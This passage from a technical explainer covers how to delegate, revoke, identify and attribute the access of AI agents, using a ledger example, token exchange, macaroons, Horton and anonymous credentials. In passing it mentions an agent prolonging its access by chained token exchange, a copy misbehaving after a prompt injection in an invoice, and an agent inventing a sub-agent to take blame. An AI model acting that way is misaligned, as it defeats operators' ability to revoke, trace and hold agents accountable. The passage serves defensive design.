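The currency agent's token normally keeps working after the company cancels the accounts agent's token, because Jones and colleagues treat the exchange as a single event that doesn't closely link the new token to the old one. An operator can build a way to pass cancellations on, but the standard doesn't provide it.

The new token can also outlive the old one by a long way. In the standard's own example of delegation, the subject token has 50 seconds left when the server issues a new token that lasts an hour. If the server allowed this at every step, an agent could keep its access going indefinitely by exchanging each token just before it expired. The server can prevent this by never giving a new token a later expiry time than the token it replaces:

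*e*ᵢ₊₁ ≤ *e*ᵢ

Here *e*ᵢ is the expiry time of the token after *i* exchanges. Every token in the chain then expires by *e*₀, the expiry time of the original. Under this rule, the currency agent's token above would have to expire at 09:05, when the accounts agent's token does, instead of 09:07. The drawback is that a long conversion would need an original token that lasts longer or a new hand-over.

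With macaroons, the ledger can cancel everything derived from `ledger-58` by blocking that identifier, but this also cuts off the accounts agent. To let the ledger cancel only the currency agent's access, the accounts agent can add a caveat with a unique label for each hand-over, such as `grant = currency-0930`. The ledger can then refuse any macaroon with that label, which the currency agent can't remove. The ledger has to keep the label on its blocklist only until the macaroon expires.

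Two agents may also independently give the same recipient access. If the audit agent has granted the currency agent access too, cancelling the accounts agent's grant shouldn't end the currency agent's work for the audit agent. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a research system that records grants as a graph and lets an agent keep its access while at least one independent path of grants leading to it remains valid. This suits shared agents, but an administrator who wants to stop a compromised currency agent has to cancel every path or block the agent.

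Cancelling an agent's access does not recover data it has already read. Zhou and Zhang note that a delegated agent may keep working after the delegating agent has changed its plan, and that saved results can remain after access to the source ends. The furniture maker would have to ask the currency company to delete its copy of the invoices.

### Linking an agent to a person or a platform

The name in an actor claim is useful only if someone reliable has connected it to a real agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, for this purpose. One token identifies the user, another describes the agent, and a third, the delegation token, links the two and sets out what the agent may do. A service could then check both the agent and the person who authorised it.

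South and colleagues would also let users describe limits in ordinary language, which software would turn into fixed rules that people can inspect. This would help the finance clerk, who probably can't write access rules, but the software could misinterpret the request. Zhou and Zhang say the correctness of similar systems depends on whether the translation keeps the restriction the user intended. For example, "Only this month's timber invoices" could mean the invoices dated September or those due in September.

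In Carleton's Workload Authorization Grant, the platform that hosts the agents vouches for each one in a signed statement. The statement contains an identifier that must be unique within the issuer, stay the same if someone renames the agent, and never be reassigned to another agent. An investigator who finds the identifier in an old log therefore knows that it doesn't belong to a newer agent. Two platforms might use the same identifier by chance, so the log must also include the issuer, unless the identifier is a full web-style address that already contains it.

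Carleton's draft covers agents acting on their own behalf, so the agent is the subject of its own token. When the currency agent works for the clerk, the clerk should be the subject and the agent should be the actor. Carleton expects his design to combine with actor claims in this way but leaves the details to later documents. He also hasn't written most of the draft's part on attribution yet. In his outline, the authorisation server logs each token's serial number and the services log the agent's identifier.

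### What an agent's name refers to

Suppose the furniture maker's log shows that `accounts-agent` posted a false total. The name could refer to the model, the software, one running copy of the software, or the task that copy was doing. Each is useful for a different part of an investigation.

| What the name refers to | Same after a restart? | Shared by parallel copies? | What an administrator can do with it |
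|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Yes | Yes, and by other companies' agents | Look for the same fault wherever the model is in use |
| The software and its configuration | Yes, until someone changes it | Yes | Withdraw a faulty version |
| The running instance | No | No | Stop one process |
| The task | Yes, if the new process resumes the task | Yes, if they work on the same task | Find out who asked for the work and which agents took part |

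*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes BAID, a system that identifies an agent by a cryptographic commitment to its program. A commitment works much like a hash here, so changing the program changes the identifier. The agent produces a zero-knowledge proof that lets a service verify that this exact program ran, without revealing the program's private inputs. BAID also ties the agent to a human owner and checks the owner's biometric data before letting anyone operate the agent.

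With an ordinary key, someone who replaces the agent's program but keeps the key can still sign requests. The proof addresses this weakness, but two copies of the program have the same identifier. If the program calls a model on another company's computers, the proof covers the program but not how the model produced its answer. It also wouldn't reveal a prompt injection, because the program would still be running as its developers wrote it.

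Naming each instance solves the problem of copies but creates many names. Bucci and colleagues ask what identity should mean for an agent that starts every hour, works for a few seconds and stops, which adds up to 8,760 instances a year. If each instance has only its own name, the log can't show that they all came from one configuration, but a shared name would hide which one failed.

The ledger can avoid this choice by recording several names for each request:

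```text
time=09:03:10 user=clerk-17 agent=currency-agent
instance=key-8f2c task=close-2026-09 action=read-invoices
```

The instance field here is a shortened hash of that copy's public key. The task field could use the workflow identifier that Prasad and colleagues propose. An administrator could then stop one copy, every copy of that agent, or everything involved in the September task.

### When copies share a key

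Suppose the furniture maker runs 12 copies of the accounts agent at the end of the year, and each makes 50 requests to the ledger. One copy reads an invoice with an injected instruction and starts to misbehave. If every copy has its own key, the administrator can examine that copy's 50 requests and cancel its key. If they all share one key, the administrator has to search all 600 requests, and cancelling the key stops the other 11 copies too.

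A shared key also makes theft harder to notice. A thief who connects to the ledger with a copied key looks like one more copy of the agent. If only one process normally used each key, the thief would stand out by connecting from a second place or while the real agent was idle.

Copies of an agent can accidentally share a private key. If an administrator saves an image of a running agent, including its memory, and starts three machines from it, all three will have the same key. After each start or restore, the harness should therefore generate a new key and get a new credential for it before the agent does any work. The new credential can keep the agent's permanent name.

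### Horton

A protocol called Horton lets a service that uses capabilities know whom to hold responsible, without changing the programs or the capability system they run on. Miller, Donnelley and Karp describe it in *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* (2007). It is an answer from supporters of capabilities to critics, who have long argued that a service can't know this because a capability works for anyone who holds it.

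Horton places a small program at each end of every connection. The one on the sender's side is called a proxy, and the one on the receiver's side is called a stub. Each has a label for the party at the other end, and either party can shut off its own end. For the ledger, a hand-over would work roughly like this:

1. The accounts agent already reaches the ledger through a stub labelled "accounts agent".
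2. It asks that stub to create access for the currency agent.
3. The ledger creates a second stub, labelled "currency agent", and seals the access to it so that only the currency agent can open it.
4. The accounts agent passes on the sealed access with its request for the conversion.
5. The currency agent opens it, with a check that it really came from the ledger, and creates a proxy labelled "ledger".
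6. The currency agent's requests now arrive through its own stub, and the ledger logs them under that label.

The sealing prevents two kinds of false blame. Without the seal in step 3, the accounts agent could use the new stub to make requests itself, and the ledger would attribute those requests to the currency agent. Without the check in step 5, the accounts agent could supply a fake ledger, and the currency agent would blame the real ledger for the fake one's wrong figures.

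The accounts agent doesn't have to use Horton. It could give the currency agent its own access directly, but the ledger would treat the accounts agent as responsible for everything the currency agent did. Miller and colleagues rely on this to encourage honest hand-overs. The incentive works on the company that runs the agent, but it works on a language model only if the company has built the rule into the model's harness.

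Horton and actor claims both let the ledger attribute a request to the currency agent, but they depend on different parties. An actor claim is as reliable as the authorisation server that wrote it. With Horton, the ledger creates each new connection and keeps its own record, so it needs no central server. It can also cut off the currency agent immediately by closing one stub. However, the ledger has to take part in every hand-over, whereas the holder of a macaroon can narrow its permissions and share it without involving the ledger.

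A label doesn't prove that two parties are independent. The accounts agent could invent a "currency agent" that it controls, introduce it to the ledger, and then blame that agent for any damage. Miller and colleagues therefore say that the ledger should hold the accounts agent responsible until the two are known to be separate, and only then move the blame to the currency agent. Actor claims need the same caution if an agent can easily create new names.

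Miller and colleagues wrote versions of Horton in Java and in E, a programming language built around capabilities. A company would have to adapt the Horton protocol to use it between web services.

It's also uncertain how useful blame is when the wrongdoer is an agent. Bucci and colleagues suggest passing responsibility back along the chain, so that each party answers for whomever it chose. The ledger's owner would hold the accounts agent's operator responsible, and the operator would hold the currency company responsible. But they also write that being unable to punish an agent removes nearly all the benefit of tracing, and that blaming the person who wrote a harmless prompt seems unfair. The claim about tracing goes too far, because even if nobody deserves punishment, the furniture maker needs to know which connection to close, which postings to correct and which company to ask for a repair.

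### What stable names reveal

An identifier that helps an investigator trace an agent's actions can also help a service build a profile. If the finance clerk's agent uses one permanent identifier at a supplier, a bank and a travel site, those companies can combine their records. They could learn where the clerk travels and what the furniture maker buys, even if none of them sees the clerk's name.

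A credential may disclose more than the identifier. The sample statement in Carleton's draft includes the agent's display name, its team, its role and the discussion channel it works in. The customer's own systems need some of this to set permissions, but an outside supplier could use it to work out how the customer organises its staff.

In BAID, Lin and colleagues store each agent's record on a blockchain, where anyone can look up which owner record it belongs to. They designed the identity check to keep the owner's legal identity private, but anyone who learned who owns one agent would also know who owns every other agent linked to the same owner record.

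A company can reduce this linking by giving its agent a different identifier and key for each service and keeping a private list that connects the identifiers. The keys must differ because a public key used at two services would also link them. Prasad and colleagues' draft similarly lets the authorisation server show a recipient the whole chain of actors, selected actors or only the current one, while the workflow's identifier stays the same. An investigator can still reconstruct what happened from the server's records, but only if its operator keeps them safe and is willing to share them.

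### Anonymous credentials with a limit

Some services don't need to identify their callers. A public exchange-rate feed, for example, mainly needs to prevent any one user from overloading it. Two designs under discussion at the IETF, Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) and Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), aim to do this without identifying the user. Engineers at Cloudflare have promoted both for controlling traffic from AI agents.

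With a limit of 100 look-ups a day, a credential like ARC would work as follows:

1. An issuer checks the agent's operator once, for example through a paid account, and issues a credential with a secret *k* that the issuer never sees.
2. For each look-up, the harness picks a number *i* from 1 to 100 that it hasn't yet used that day, and computes a tag *t* = *F*(*k*, day, *i*). The function *F* produces values that look random to anyone without *k*.
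3. The harness sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof that it has a genuine credential and that *i* is within the limit.
4. The service checks the proof and refuses any tag it has already received.

The hundred-and-first look-up would have to reuse a number, which would produce a tag the service has already received. Until then, the service can't tell whether two look-ups came from the same agent. Copying the credential doesn't raise the limit, because all the copies draw on the same 100 tags.

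The service gives up most of its ability to trace abuse. If one look-up turns out to be part of an attack, the service can't find the attacker's other look-ups, block the agent or tell the issuer which customer to investigate. It can only limit the damage, and an attacker with 50 accounts could still make 5,000 look-ups a day. ACT gives the service slightly more control. The agent spends credits from a balance and receives the remainder as a new credential that the service can't connect to the old one. After a suspicious request, the service can return fewer credits without learning whose they are.

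The anonymity also has limits. An agent that always connects from the same network address is easy to recognise, and if only three companies hold credentials from an issuer, each use of one can be narrowed down to those three.

These credentials would be a poor choice for the ledger or the supplier's portal, which have to apply one customer's permissions and correct that customer's mistakes. The currency agent could reasonably use one to look up public exchange rates. Its harness could still record the task for each look-up, so the currency company could trace a wrong rate to a task even though the feed's operator could not.
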